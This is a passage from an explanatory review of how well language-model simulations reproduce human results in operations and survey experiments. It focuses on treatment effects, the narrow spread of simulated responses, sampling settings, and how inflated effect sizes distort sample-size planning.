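This difference in size is enough to reverse another finding from the same experiment. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, reported that biased judgement costs people more accuracy in stable markets than in unstable ones. For anyone who follows the updating rule exactly, the average squared forecast error settles at

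n² + (c² + α²n²) / (α(2 − α))

With the human values from the replication report, the typical error (the square root of this expression) is 8% to 11% above the minimum in the stable market and 1% to 3% above it in the unstable one. With GPT-4's values, it is 4% above the minimum in the stable market and 30% above it in the unstable one. These percentages are approximate because people's actual forecasts are more complicated than the rule, but the gap is wide. A researcher who used GPT-4 to decide where forecasters most need help would choose the wrong market, even after replicating both hypotheses.

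Ten models passed the forecast-sharing test, which requires only that two slopes be positive. One slope measures how much a manufacturer's message rises for each unit of its private forecast, and it was 0.39 for GPT-4 and 0.99 for Qwen-32B. Both models count as replicating human behaviour, although only Qwen-32B's manufacturer was almost perfectly honest.

### The queueing experiment

No model passed both parts of the queueing experiment, and the models failed in different ways. Four consumers arrive in random order and decide whether to buy a product that is equally likely to be worth $3.50 or nothing. The firm delivers one unit a week and each week of waiting costs $1, so someone who buys after two others have bought waits three weeks. Anyone who doesn't buy keeps an endowment of $4.

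When nobody knows the quality, a longer wait only lowers the payoff from buying. Buying yields $4 − $1 + $1.75 = $4.75 on average at a one-week wait and $3.75 at two weeks, so it is worthwhile only at one week. In the other condition, each consumer has a 50% chance of knowing the quality. *Inferring Quality from Wait Time* (Kremer and Debo, 2016) explains that good products then tend to have longer waits, so uninformed consumers can use the wait as a signal of quality. The theory implies that an empty queue suggests low quality, an effect known as "empty restaurant syndrome", and that a long queue suggests high quality, which partly offsets the cost of waiting.

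Davis and Flicker (2023) found both effects at both sites in *Replication Report for “Inferring Quality from Wait Time”*. At a one-week wait, the presence of informed consumers cut purchases from 95% to 80% at South Carolina and from 94% to 68% at Michigan, compared with a drop from 95% to 68% in the original study. The long-queue effect at South Carolina had a p-value of 0.021, so the result from these students would also have failed at the 0.01 threshold.

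The three GPT models reproduced the first effect but not the second. GPT-4's purchases at one week fell from 100% to 11.7%, a drop of 88 percentage points, compared with 15 to 27 for people. GPT-3.5's fell from 36.6% to 11.6%, a 25-point drop similar to people's, but its starting rate was almost 60 points lower than theirs. At longer waits, all three models rarely bought in either condition.

DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-32B and Qwen-72B did the reverse. When the wait was three weeks, adding informed consumers raised Qwen-32B's purchases from 1.0% to 51.4% and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.7% to 89.1%. When it was one week, all three models bought nearly every time, with or without informed consumers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may more easily infer that a long queue is good news than that an empty one is bad news.

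The purchase rates don't establish this, because a consumer can recognise that an empty queue is bad news and still be right to buy. Suppose every uninformed consumer buys when the wait is one week, meaning the queue is empty. If the product is good, only the first of the four arrivals sees an empty queue, so an arrival has a 1/4 chance of seeing one. If the product is bad, an arrival sees an empty queue whenever everyone earlier was informed, so the chance is (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛)/4, or about 47%. An empty queue therefore lowers the probability that the product is good from 50% to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.47), or 35%. Buying then yields $3 + 0.35 × $3.50 = $4.22 on average, which is still more than $4. If no uninformed consumer ever buys, the probability is 32%, and buying is still the better choice.

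So a consumer who maximises the average payoff should buy at one week in both conditions, as DeepSeek-V3 and the two larger Qwen models almost always did. Maximising the average payoff does not explain people's behaviour, but risk aversion could. Ordinary inconsistency could too, because people make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal in value, and the presence of informed consumers reduces the gain from buying from 75 cents to roughly 20.

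A rough calculation suggests that inconsistency could account for most of the effect. The calculation assumes the log-odds of buying are proportional to the expected gain. A 95% purchase rate at a gain of 75 cents implies log-odds of 2.94, or 3.9 per dollar. If 68% of uninformed consumers buy at a one-week wait, the gain when informed consumers are present is about 17 cents, and the predicted purchase rate is 66%. The observed rate was 68% both in the original study and at Michigan.

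If this is the right explanation, a model with too little randomness would miss the average effect as well as the spread. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that Qwen-32B failed the queueing experiment at the default temperature but could match the human results at higher ones.

Passing one part of the test can also be misleading. LLaMA-8B and Qwen-7B satisfied the long-queue hypothesis, although their informed consumers, who only have to compare two known payoffs, chose correctly just 69% and 70% of the time. These errors make the queue a much weaker signal of quality. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend checking separately whether informed consumers generate the signal and whether uninformed consumers use it.

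### Larger collections of findings

Nine experiments are a small sample, and other researchers have checked many more effects. *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar* (Chen, Kirshner and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 18 decision biases relevant to operations managers. According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, the models showed human-like bias in about half of the cases. They were often more accurate than people on problems with explicit mathematics or probabilities, and more biased when a problem was complicated or ambiguous. Framing, reference points and the prospect of regret influenced their answers, and the models were highly overconfident.

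This pattern only roughly predicts where a simulation will miss a human bias. It fits the one-week queue, where some models made the profitable choice more reliably than people did, but not the newsvendor task. The probabilities in that task are equally explicit, yet GPT-4 ordered 171 units of a product for which the best order was 75.

In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas*, Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024) repeated 45 marketing studies with 19,447 participants simulated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They matched each sample to the original in size and personal characteristics, and showed the model the same texts and images. The simulation reproduced 76% of 111 main effects, the same share that Cui and colleagues found for 618 main effects from psychology studies.

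Adding 22 interaction effects, where the size of one effect depends on another factor, lowered the overall rate to 68%. This implies the simulation reproduced only 6 or 7 of the 22. Researchers test many theories through interactions. The long-queue effect is an interaction because it concerns how informed consumers change people's response to waiting.

The best-known early result comes from Hewitt and colleagues in 2024. Across 70 experiments, the effects GPT-4 predicted correlated at about 0.85 with those observed in people, but the predictions were too large. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive factor doesn't change the correlation. If three real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the predictions are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1, but a regression of the real effects on the predicted ones has a slope of 0.5, which shows that the predictions are twice as large as they should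 be.

Researchers who use a simulation to plan a human study will recruit too few participants if the simulation overestimates the effect. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the standardised effect size, so a prediction of twice the true effect leads to a sample a quarter of the right size. A study designed for 90% power would then have about 37%.

### What agreement on averages can support

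The best argument for relying on these checks is that many behavioural theories predict only a direction. Prospective accounting, for example, predicts larger orders under own financing, but not how much larger. If a simulation reliably gave the right sign for such hypotheses, it would help researchers choose which ones to test in human experiments, even if every magnitude were wrong.

Exact agreement would also be unreasonable to expect, because human samples differ from one another. The effect of the payment schemes ranged from 0.90 to 1.98 widgets across the original study and the two Michigan runs. The range across human samples is therefore a fairer target than any single figure. GPT-4's effect of 1.6 widgets falls within that range, but its 88-point drop in the queueing experiment is far outside the human range for that experiment.

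The argument is weaker when the direction was easy to get right. Forecasting, forecast sharing and the newsvendor task account for 30 of the 54 passes. On the other six experiments, the models passed 24 of 66 tests, or 36%. A researcher can check how demanding a test is by running it on a simple agent, such as one that always orders 150 units. If that agent passes, a language model's pass is weak evidence that it responds to the treatment as people do.

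Which simulation looks better can also depend on whether we compare averages or treatment effects. In one version of the widget task, Zhang and colleagues told LLaMA-70B to explain its reasoning before each order. Its average order rose from 9.20 to 9.96 under own financing and from 7.93 to 9.51 under customer financing. Both averages moved closer to the human ones, which Zhang and colleagues count as an improvement.

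But the treatment effect, which is what prospective accounting is about, fell from 1.26 widgets to 0.45. The first figure is within the range of effects in the human samples, and the second is half the smallest human effect. The two schemes always produce the same profit, and there is less reason to treat them differently once a model has calculated this.

Zhang and colleagues' pass rates also don't carry over to the models most researchers would choose in late 2026, because the study excluded dedicated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Better reasoning might help a simulated consumer interpret a long queue, but it might also remove the biases that the experiments are designed to measure, such as those behind the price bubble that was missing from Henning and Camerer's simulated market.

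## Checking the spread and shape of responses

Two groups can have the same average even when their individual responses differ widely. Suppose five people order 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 widgets, and five simulated participants all order 6. Both groups average 6, so comparing the averages would reveal no error, even though four of the five people ordered a quantity that no simulated participant did.

### Measuring the gap between two distributions

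The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that responses must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the groups are the same size, the researcher sorts both, pairs the smallest response with the smallest and so on, and averages the gaps. For the ten orders above, this gives:

(|2 − 6| + |4 − 6| + |6 − 6| + |8 − 6| + |10 − 6|) / 5 = 12/5 = 2.4 widgets

Groups of different sizes need a more general formula, which *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) also uses:

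W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

Here F(x) is the share of human responses at or below x, and G(x) is the same share for simulated responses. In the example, the shares differ by 0.2 from 2 to 4 widgets, by 0.4 from 4 to 8, and by 0.2 from 8 to 10, which again gives 2.4.

The result is in the outcome's own units. Zhang and colleagues chose this measure because it counts an order one unit off as closer than an order ten units off. Measures that treat every answer as a separate category ignore that difference. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) applied Zhang and colleagues' measure to memory scores, such as the longest string of digits a participant could recall.

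The distance between two samples is rarely exactly zero, even when they come from the same population, so Zhang and colleagues also calculated the distance between human samples from different sites. Larger samples reduce sampling error, but they don't remove a real difference between the model and people. In *Bad Dice Players*, models drew numbers from a stated distribution, and the error eventually stopped falling even as the models drew more numbers.

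A distance doesn't show what is wrong with the simulated responses. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated two more figures, the mean mismatch (the difference between the two averages) and the dispersion mismatch (the difference between the two standard deviations). In the example, these are 0 and 2.83. They don't add up to the Wasserstein distance, since 2.83 is already more than 2.4. An exact split exists only if the researcher squares the gaps between paired responses before averaging them:

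average squared gap = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2σ₁σ₂(1 − r)

The σs are the two standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the two sets of responses after they are sorted and paired. The last term measures the difference in shape and is zero if one distribution is a shifted or stretched copy of the other. In the example, the average squared gap is 8, all of it from the difference between the standard deviations.

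### Spread in the operations experiments

All eleven models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave responses that differed substantially from people's, though larger models usually came closer. GPT-4 was the best model overall on the widget task, and the researchers put its average within 0.04 widgets of the human average. But the Wasserstein distance between its responses and the human ones was 0.78 widgets under own financing and 1.07 under customer financing, roughly half the size of the original treatment effect.

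Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the gaps in LLaMA-70B, one of the stronger models. Differences in dispersion accounted for more than 70% of the distance in four experiments: the Beer Distribution Game, reserve prices, forecasting, and the newsvendor task with high- and low-profit products. In the auction-feedback and queueing experiments, the error was mostly in the average, and the other three experiments were mixed. These shares are rough because the mismatches in average and dispersion don't add up to the distance.

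The newsvendor task shows the problem most clearly. People's orders for the high-profit product covered a wide range, while those of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-72B, LLaMA-70B and GPT-4 piled up on a few values. A firm that relied on such a simulation would underestimate what ordering mistakes cost. For this product, an order of q units instead of the optimal 225 lowers the expected profit by about (q − 225)²/50 francs, so the average loss is:

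((mean − 225)² + standard deviation²) / 50

Suppose people's orders average 185 with a standard deviation of 60. These people would lose 104 francs a round, out of a possible profit of about 1,010. Simulated participants whose orders had the same average but a standard deviation of 10 would lose only 34 francs.

Some of the published distances are hard to interpret. GPT-4's average high-profit order of 184 units was within the human range, but the distance between its orders and the human orders was 85 units, the second-largest of the eleven models. A narrow spread can hardly explain this distance, because a model that always ordered 184 would be only about 79 units away even if people had picked numbers at random from 1 to 300. Either GPT-4's orders clustered at values far apart, or the average and the distance come from different runs.

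A few absurd replies can also dominate the measure. In the reserve-price experiment, where buyers' valuations go up to 100, LLaMA-70B had a distance of 6 × 10²⁰ in one condition at temperature 1.5. Extreme orders cause a similar problem in the Beer Distribution Game. Researchers should therefore plot the responses before trusting a distance or a standard deviation.

### Spread in surveys

Survey researchers have found the same narrow spread of responses in comparisons with much larger human samples. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer as each of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Study. The prompt gave the respondent's age, race, gender, education, income, party, ideology and a few other details. The model rated that person's feelings towards social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

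The simulated ratings were close to the human ones on average and put the groups in nearly the same order. They varied much less, however, especially for racial and religious groups. The standard deviation of the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the opposing party was 16.1 points in the simulation and 31.4 among people. This difference alone would make a planned study seem to need only about a quarter as many participants. The simulation also exaggerated the effect, and together the two errors reduced the estimated sample size from 129 people to 16.

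Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared simulated and human answers in four large survey datasets, using predictions from models that earlier researchers had built. For a typical question, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 49%, 58% and 63% of that of the human answers in three of the datasets, and 99% in the fourth.

The simulated distributions also had the wrong shape. Ahn and colleagues measured skewness (how lopsided a distribution is) for 133 questions in one dataset and found a correlation of 0.40 between simulated and human skewness. When they compressed the human answers to match the mean and spread of the simulated ones, the skewness of the compressed answers still had a correlation of 0.75 with that of the original human answers, so the narrow spread explains only part of the difference in shape.

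### Why simulated responses vary so little

The most basic explanation is that one model stands in for many people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) divides the variance of human responses (the square of the standard deviation) into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | person)] + Var(E[Y | person])

The spread of responses has two parts. The first is how much each person's responses vary from one occasion to the next, and the second is how much people's averages differ from one another. In the widget task, every simulated participant gets the same prompt, so their averages differ almost entirely because of random sampling.

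There is good evidence that the second part is large in people. In one dataset that Ahn and colleagues used, about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. About 61% of the variance in how people differed from the average answer persisted between the two occasions. Models lack such stable traits. Lin (2026) treats this as a basic measurement problem in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, and cites a study in which models agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts.

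In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people interpret words such as "only", the model gave the same rating on every run in some conditions, even at temperature 1. The paper describes variation between runs as noise around a single judgement, whereas people's ratings differ because they interpret the sentence differently.

Instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, may also reduce the spread of responses. Aher and colleagues got the implausibly exact estimates only from later GPT models, and suggested that training for truthfulness was responsible. In Ahn and colleagues' comparison, the only dataset with a human-like spread came from the original GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning. However, that result is based on four political questions, and the older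 models also differ from newer ones in size and training data.

Zhang and colleagues can't settle the matter because they tested only instruction-tuned models. They credit the tuning with helping the models reproduce human effects, but they didn't test that either, since they had no untuned versions for comparison. Giving one model the same prompts before and after tuning would be a direct test.

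Explicit reasoning could also narrow the spread, since a model that works out the best order should reach a similar answer each time. The operations experiments only weakly support this, because the models' responses already varied too little when they weren't asked to reason, and asking them to reason usually changed the spread only slightly. Reasoning may matter more for dedicated reasoning models, which the study left out.

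A simulated participant's responses can stop varying because the model settles on one action and repeats it, which Zhang and colleagues call "freezing". They had LLaMA-70B write out its reasoning before every decision. A second model then scored the text from 0 to 1 for three habits: averaging past observations, adjusting to recent outcomes, and justifying the same action again (freezing). In many experiments, simulated participants with high freezing scores were further from the human distribution. The link was particularly strong for reserve prices and forecast sharing.

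Unlike a model that freezes on one order, people in such tasks often change their orders after a bad round or follow the latest demand figure even when it is pure noise. But the correlation between freezing and low variation is close to true by definition, since repeating an action produces a small spread. It shows that the missing variation is from round to round, though it doesn't explain why the model freezes.

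### Attempts to widen the spread

In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, asking LLaMA-70B to explain its reasoning before answering often reduced the Wasserstein distance, mainly by moving the average closer to the human one, as on the widget task. It improved the spread in only some of the experiments. When it moved the average away from the human one, the distance increased. For reserve prices with a single bidder, for example, it rose from 8.0 to 11.0 at temperature 1.

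The researchers also removed individual stages of the reasoning, such as the analysis of demand, to see which ones mattered. In the newsvendor task, some stages helped on their own even though the full chain of reasoning did not. We therefore can't assume that more reasoning makes a simulation more or less humanlike.

**Temperature and sampling rules.** A higher temperature can add variety only if the model already gives other answers some probability. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) asked models for word associations and counted the different first answers to each cue word. A sample of 100 people gave 38.4 on average. At temperature 2, Mistral gave 33.8 and Llama 27.5, but Qwen, the largest model, gave only 2.6 because it put so much probability on its first choice.

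High temperatures also produce nonsense. Suppose a model gives an order of 10 a probability of 99.9% and spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over 100,000 irrelevant tokens. The combined probability of the irrelevant tokens rises to 32% at temperature 1.5 and 91% at temperature 2. Researchers can limit this by sampling only from the k most likely tokens (top-k), the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (top-p), or the tokens with at least a chosen fraction of the top token's probability (min-p).

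Zhang and colleagues tried 144 combinations of these rules with temperatures from 0.5 to 4 and collected more than four million model replies. The best settings reduced the distance between Qwen-32B's responses and people's by 12% to 76%, depending on the experiment, and reduced Qwen-7B's by 4% to 51%. With tuned settings, Qwen-32B matched the default versions of Qwen-72B and GPT-4 in most experiments.

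The improvement was uneven. For reserve prices with one bidder, Qwen-32B's distance fell from 8.0 at temperature 1 to 3.2 at temperature 4. On the widget task under own financing, the distance stayed near 1.9 up to temperature 1.9, rose to 2.1 at higher temperatures, and could not be measured reliably above temperature 3.0 because too many runs failed. In many experiments, the share of runs with usable answers fell sharply above temperature 1.5. The program allowed three attempts at each answer and dropped runs in which all three failed, so the reported distances describe only the remaining runs.

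The best setting also differed between experiments, and finding it required human data. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings that produced responses closest to the human ones, and measured the improvement against those same human responses. This probably makes the gains look larger than they would be in a new experiment with no human responses to tune against.

**Personas.** Giving each simulated participant a different description should make responses more varied, but may not make them varied enough. Bisbee and colleagues gave their simulated respondents detailed descriptions, and the answers still varied too little. Respondents of the same party and race answered too similarly, while simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, often by 10 to 20 points. The simulated electorate therefore looked more polarised than the real one.

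This affected the relationships between variables too. When Bisbee and colleagues related the ratings to respondents' characteristics, 48% of the simulated coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign.

Richer descriptions of each person help somewhat. Ahn and colleagues tested how well GPT-4.1 could predict the way each person's answer differed from the average. It predicted 0.1% of the variance in these differences with no description, 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with a full record of the person's earlier survey answers. A simple regression on the same records, trained on other people's answers to the question, reached 9.0%, so the records contained information that the model didn't use.

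*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* reviewed 21 simulation studies, nine of which had checked the variance of the responses. Only two of the nine found variance comparable to people's, and differences in persona type, model and temperature did not explain why those two did. The paper concludes that low variation is a basic feature of current models. Nine studies that differ in many other ways are too few to establish that, but they suggest that no standard setting fixes the problem.

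### Human variation or only noise

A simulation can match the spread of human responses without reproducing any of the differences between people. Suppose that people's average orders in the widget task have a standard deviation of 1.3 widgets, and that each person's orders vary from round to round with a standard deviation of 2. Single orders then have a standard deviation of √(1.3² + 2²) ≈ 2.4. A researcher could raise a model's temperature until its orders had this spread, and the Wasserstein distance between the human and simulated distributions of single orders could fall to zero.

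All of the added variation would be within each simulated participant, and most of it would cancel out over 25 rounds. If the rounds were independent, participants' averages would have a standard deviation of 2.4/5 = 0.48 in the simulation, compared with √(1.3² + 2²/25) = 1.36 among people. The significance test for the payment schemes uses the standard deviation of these averages. A researcher should therefore calculate the spread within and between participants separately, and compare each with the human figure.

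Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on human data, can fail in a similar way. In Ahn and colleagues' comparison, one model was fine-tuned on participants' earlier survey answers. This raised the spread of its answers to a typical question from 63% to 93% of the human spread, which would look like a success to anyone who checked only the spread. But the model became worse at predicting how individuals would differ on particular questions, and the average error in the question means rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

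Raising the temperature has a similar drawback. In the word-association study, answers became less typical of people as they became more varied. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that simulated cooperation rates varied too little and, as an exploratory test, mixed in agents that chose at random between cooperating and defecting in every round. This cruder method makes the results more variable whether or not any real participant chooses at random.

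Random noise may be adequate for some purposes. An engineer testing whether a queue can cope with erratic arrivals, for instance, may only need the total amount of variation to be right. But a researcher studying why customers differ needs the variation to come from the customers rather than from random noise.

### When variation is part of the theory

In some theories, people's errors produce the average effect. Quantal response equilibrium is a model of games in which players choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always, and allow for the same kind of error in others. For a single decision maker, a common version gives each option q this probability:

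P(q) = exp(λπ(q)) / Σ exp(λπ(k))

Here π(q) is the expected profit from q, and the sum runs over all the options k. If λ is 0, the person chooses at random. As λ grows, they choose the best option more reliably.

*Bounded Rationality in Newsvendor Models* (Su, 2008) applied this idea to stock orders. People typically order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one, which researchers call the pull to centre. The error account explains this without assuming that people prefer the centre. When demand lies between 1 and 300 and the best order is 225, there is far more room to err downwards than upwards, so random mistakes lower the average order.

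The loss formula for this product determines the size of the effect. Because the loss grows with (q − 225)², the probabilities form a bell curve around 225 with a standard deviation of 5/√λ, cut off at 0 and 300. The low-profit product has the same curve around 75. These curves give the averages for different amounts of error.

| Standard deviation of the curve before the cut-off | Average high-profit order | Average low-profit order |
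|---|---|---|
| 10 | 225 | 75 |
| 50 | 218 | 82 |
| 100 | 190 | 110 |
| 150 | 172 | 128 |
| People, three samples | 177–196 | 131–135 |

On this account, the effect would disappear without the errors. A simulated participant that made few errors would therefore order close to 225 and 75, so its orders would differ from people's in their average as well as their spread.

Qwen-32B ordered an average of 150 units of the high-profit product, but its orders clustered on a few values. Under the error account, an average of 150 would require completely random orders, with a standard deviation of about 87. Qwen-32B must have reached the centre in another way, perhaps by ordering the average demand. It passed the test for the pull to centre, but its result can't support the theory that scattered errors cause that pull.

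Experiments with people suggest that errors are only part of the explanation. The formula predicts equally large deviations for the two products, but people ordered 29 to 48 units too few of the high-profit product and 56 to 60 too many of the low-profit one. *The Effect of Payment Schemes on Inventory Decisions* poses a further problem for the formula, which predicts identical orders under the two payment schemes because they give identical profits.

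*Do Random Errors Explain Newsvendor Behavior?* tested this last implication directly. If orders depend only on profits and random errors, the context of the choice shouldn't affect them. It did, which points to strategies such as starting from average demand or chasing the latest demand figure. Some explanations combine random errors with other factors. *Newsvendor “Pull-to-Center” Effect* replicated the bias and explained individual decisions with a model of memory, reinforcement and probabilistic choice. In a rival model, people also dislike leftover stock and missed sales; *Impulse Balance in the Newsvendor Game* describes that model as partly an extension of Su's.

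It would be circular to test these theories by raising a model's temperature until its orders are as scattered as people's. Random noise between 1 and 300 pulls any average towards the middle, so the bias would appear whatever process produced the model's original orders.

Raising the temperature also adds the wrong kind of error. In Su's theory, mistakes become rarer as they cost more. If all prices and costs were ten times as high and λ stayed the same, the standard deviation of orders would fall from 100 to 32, and the average high-profit order would rise from 190 to 224. Temperature changes token probabilities and has no built-in connection with profit. Researchers can check for such a connection by running the simulation at both price levels. If orders vary just as much at the higher level, the added randomness doesn't behave like the errors in Su's theory.

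## Reading a significant result from simulated participants

If simulated responses vary less than human ones, a simulated study can produce a smaller p-value than a human study that finds the same treatment effect, because a significance test compares the effect with the spread of responses. Agreement on the direction of an effect is therefore weak evidence that two data sets would lead a researcher to the same conclusion. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) treats it as an open question when simulated data support the same hypothesis tests as human data.

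### Effect, spread and sample size

Suppose an experiment has n participants in each of two conditions, and the responses in both have a standard deviation of s. Each average then has a variance of s²/n. The variances of two independent averages add up, so the standard error of their difference is √(2s²/n), or s√(2/n). Dividing the treatment effect by this standard error gives the test statistic:

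t = (treatment effect / s) × √(n/2)

The first factor is the standardised effect size, d. In large samples, a result is significant at the 5% level if t is above about 2 or below about −2. Doubling the effect or halving the spread doubles t. Doubling t through sample size alone requires four times as many participants.

If a treatment has an estimated effect of 2 units in a study with 50 people per condition and a standard deviation of 10, t is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 and the p-value is 0.32, which is not significant. If the same number of simulated participants show the same effect with a standard deviation of 4, t is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and the p-value is 0.014. Someone who compared only the p-values might think the effect was present in the simulation but not in people, although the two estimates are identical. The 95% confidence intervals, which are less misleading, run from about −2 to 6 for people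 and from 0.4 to 3.6 for the simulation, so the human data are compatible with every effect in the simulated interval.

The spread has an even larger influence on sample-size planning. For 80% power at the 5% level, the expected value of t must be about 2.80, which is the threshold of 1.96 plus a margin of 0.84 for chance variation. Solving the formula for n gives:

n per condition ≈ 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

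With the human spread, d is 0.2 and the study needs 393 people per condition. With the simulated spread, d is 0.5 and 63 seem to be enough. The required sample sizes differ by a factor of about (10/4)² = 6.25. A researcher who relied on the simulation and recruited 63 people per condition would have about a 20% chance of detecting the effect.

When responses vary very little, almost any shift between conditions is statistically significant. Lin gives the example of a manipulation that significantly changes moral judgements although all the responses lie within 0.3 points of one another on a 7-point scale. If the responses are spread evenly over that range, their standard deviation is 0.087. With 50 simulated participants per condition, a shift of 0.05 points then gives a t of 2.9, though few theories of moral judgement depend on a shift that small. If people's judgements had a standard deviation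 of 1.5 points, a human study would need about 14,000 participants per condition to detect the same shift with 80% power.

For the same reason, hypothesis-level replication is easier for models whose responses vary less. On the widget task, Zhang and colleagues ran 25 simulated participants per condition and required a p-value below 0.01. If each participant counts once, t must exceed 2.68, so the effect must be at least 0.76 times the spread. With the original students' spread of 1.264 widgets, the effect would have to be 0.96 widgets, slightly more than the 0.899 that Leider and Keppler found in their first run. For a model with half that spread, an effect of 0.48 widgets would be enough.

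### Splitting an inflated effect size

A simulated d can be too large because the responses vary too little, because the treatment effect is too large, or both. The two errors multiply:

d_sim / d_human = (effect_sim / effect_human) × (s_human / s_sim)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which lets a researcher give each error a share of the total:

ln(d_sim / d_human) = ln(effect_sim / effect_human) + ln(s_human / s_sim)

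Suppose the simulated effect is 3 instead of 2, and the spread is 4 instead of 10. Then d rises from 0.2 to 0.75, a factor of 3.75. The larger effect contributes a factor of 1.5 and the smaller spread a factor of 2.5. On a log scale, the smaller spread accounts for 69% of the inflation (0.916 of 1.322). Without logarithms, the shares would depend on which change is made first, because reducing the spread adds 0.30 to d if the effect is still 2, but 0.45 if it is already 3.

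If the only problem is that simulated responses vary too little, the treatment effect in its original units is still correct, and a researcher can report that instead of d. Changing the units doesn't help if the treatment effect itself is exaggerated.

Both errors appeared in Bisbee and colleagues' survey comparison. The estimated sample size fell from 129 people to 16, which implies that d was about 2.8 times too large. The human standard deviation was 1.95 times the simulated one, and this difference in spread accounts for roughly 64% of the inflation on a log scale.

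In experiments, the spread of responses seems to matter less. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran five published experiments with 1,052 American adults and with a simulated version of each person. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. The researchers built five kinds of simulation by prompting the model with each person's demographic details, a short self-description, survey answers, the transcript of a two-hour interview, or both the survey answers and the interview. The human and simulated samples were the same size, so any difference in significance comes from the size of the effect or the spread of responses.

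Four of the experiments showed a clear effect in people. The table gives the number of participants needed per condition for 80% power. For the fairness experiment, it gives the total number instead, because each person took part in both conditions.

| Experiment | d, people | d, demographic simulation | d, survey and interview simulation | Sample size based on people | Sample size based on survey and interview simulation |
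|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intent and harm | 0.41 | 2.52 | 0.81 | 94 | 25 |
| Fairness and emotional reactions | 0.37 | 5.61 | 2.71 | 45 | 4 |
| Third parties as peacemakers | 0.90 | 7.38 | 5.18 | 21 | 3 |
| Power and trust | 0.33 | 32.37 | 1.62 | 145 | 8 |

In the peacemaker experiment, if responses follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.90 means that a randomly chosen person from the condition with the higher average scores above a randomly chosen person from the other condition about 74% of the time. With a d of 5.18, this happens practically every time.

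Across all five experiments, the median ratio of simulated to human d was 8.2 for simulations based on demographics, 5.8 for those based on self-descriptions, 5.5 for survey answers, 5.2 for interviews, and 4.9 for survey answers and interviews together. None of the simulated effects was statistically equivalent to the human one, even with a tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations. In the fifth experiment, three of the five kinds of simulation produced a significant effect even though people showed none.

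Park and colleagues used the logarithmic formula to split the inflation for the four experiments in the table. The smaller spread accounted for 36% to 38% of it in the three simulations that used surveys, interviews or both, 40% with self-descriptions, and 54% with demographic details alone. In all but the demographic simulation, most of the inflation came from differences between conditions that were too large in the outcome's own units, so matching the human spread exactly would have left most of it in place.

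In the table, the geometric mean of the inflation in effect sizes is about 16.5 for the demographic simulation and 4.5 for the one with surveys and interviews. If the published shares apply to these averages, the richer prompts reduced the inflation due to low spread from a factor of roughly 4.6 to 1.7, but the inflation due to exaggerated effects only from roughly 3.6 to 2.6. Describing people in more detail seems to restore the variety in their responses more than it corrects the exaggerated effect of a treatment.

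The d of 32.4 comes from a yes-or-no outcome in the experiment on power and trust. All 513 demographic simulations in one condition chose the option the researchers were counting, compared with 1 of 539 in the other, a difference in shares of 0.998. The standard deviation of such an outcome is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share choosing that option. This is 0 in the first condition and 0.043 in the second, or 0.0308 when pooled, and 0.998 / 0.0308 = 32.4. If the one simulated participant who chose that option in the second condition had answered like the other 538, the pooled standard deviation would have been zero and d would have been infinite.

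With outcomes like this, errors in the effect and the spread are linked, because the spread has to shrink as the shares approach 0 and 1. Cohen's h, which compares two proportions on a transformed scale and cannot exceed 3.14, is more informative here. It was 3.06 for the demographic simulation and 0.33 for people. The choice of measure also matters across the five experiments, where the simulation's effect sizes correlated with the human ones at 0.05 when Park and colleagues used d and at 0.87 when they used h.

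The other simulations ranked the experiments by effect size much better than they predicted the sizes themselves. The effect sizes from the simulation that used surveys and interviews had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ones, although with five experiments the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.99. This simulation also matched 72.8% of individuals' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, while people repeated 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later. Accurate predictions of individual survey answers evidently don't guarantee realistic treatment effects.

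A researcher who planned the power-and-trust study from that simulation would recruit 8 people per condition and have about a 10% chance of detecting the human effect. A newer model doesn't necessarily give a better estimate of the sample size. With interview prompts, the older GPT-4o came closer than Claude Opus 5.5 to the sample size needed with human participants in three of the four experiments.

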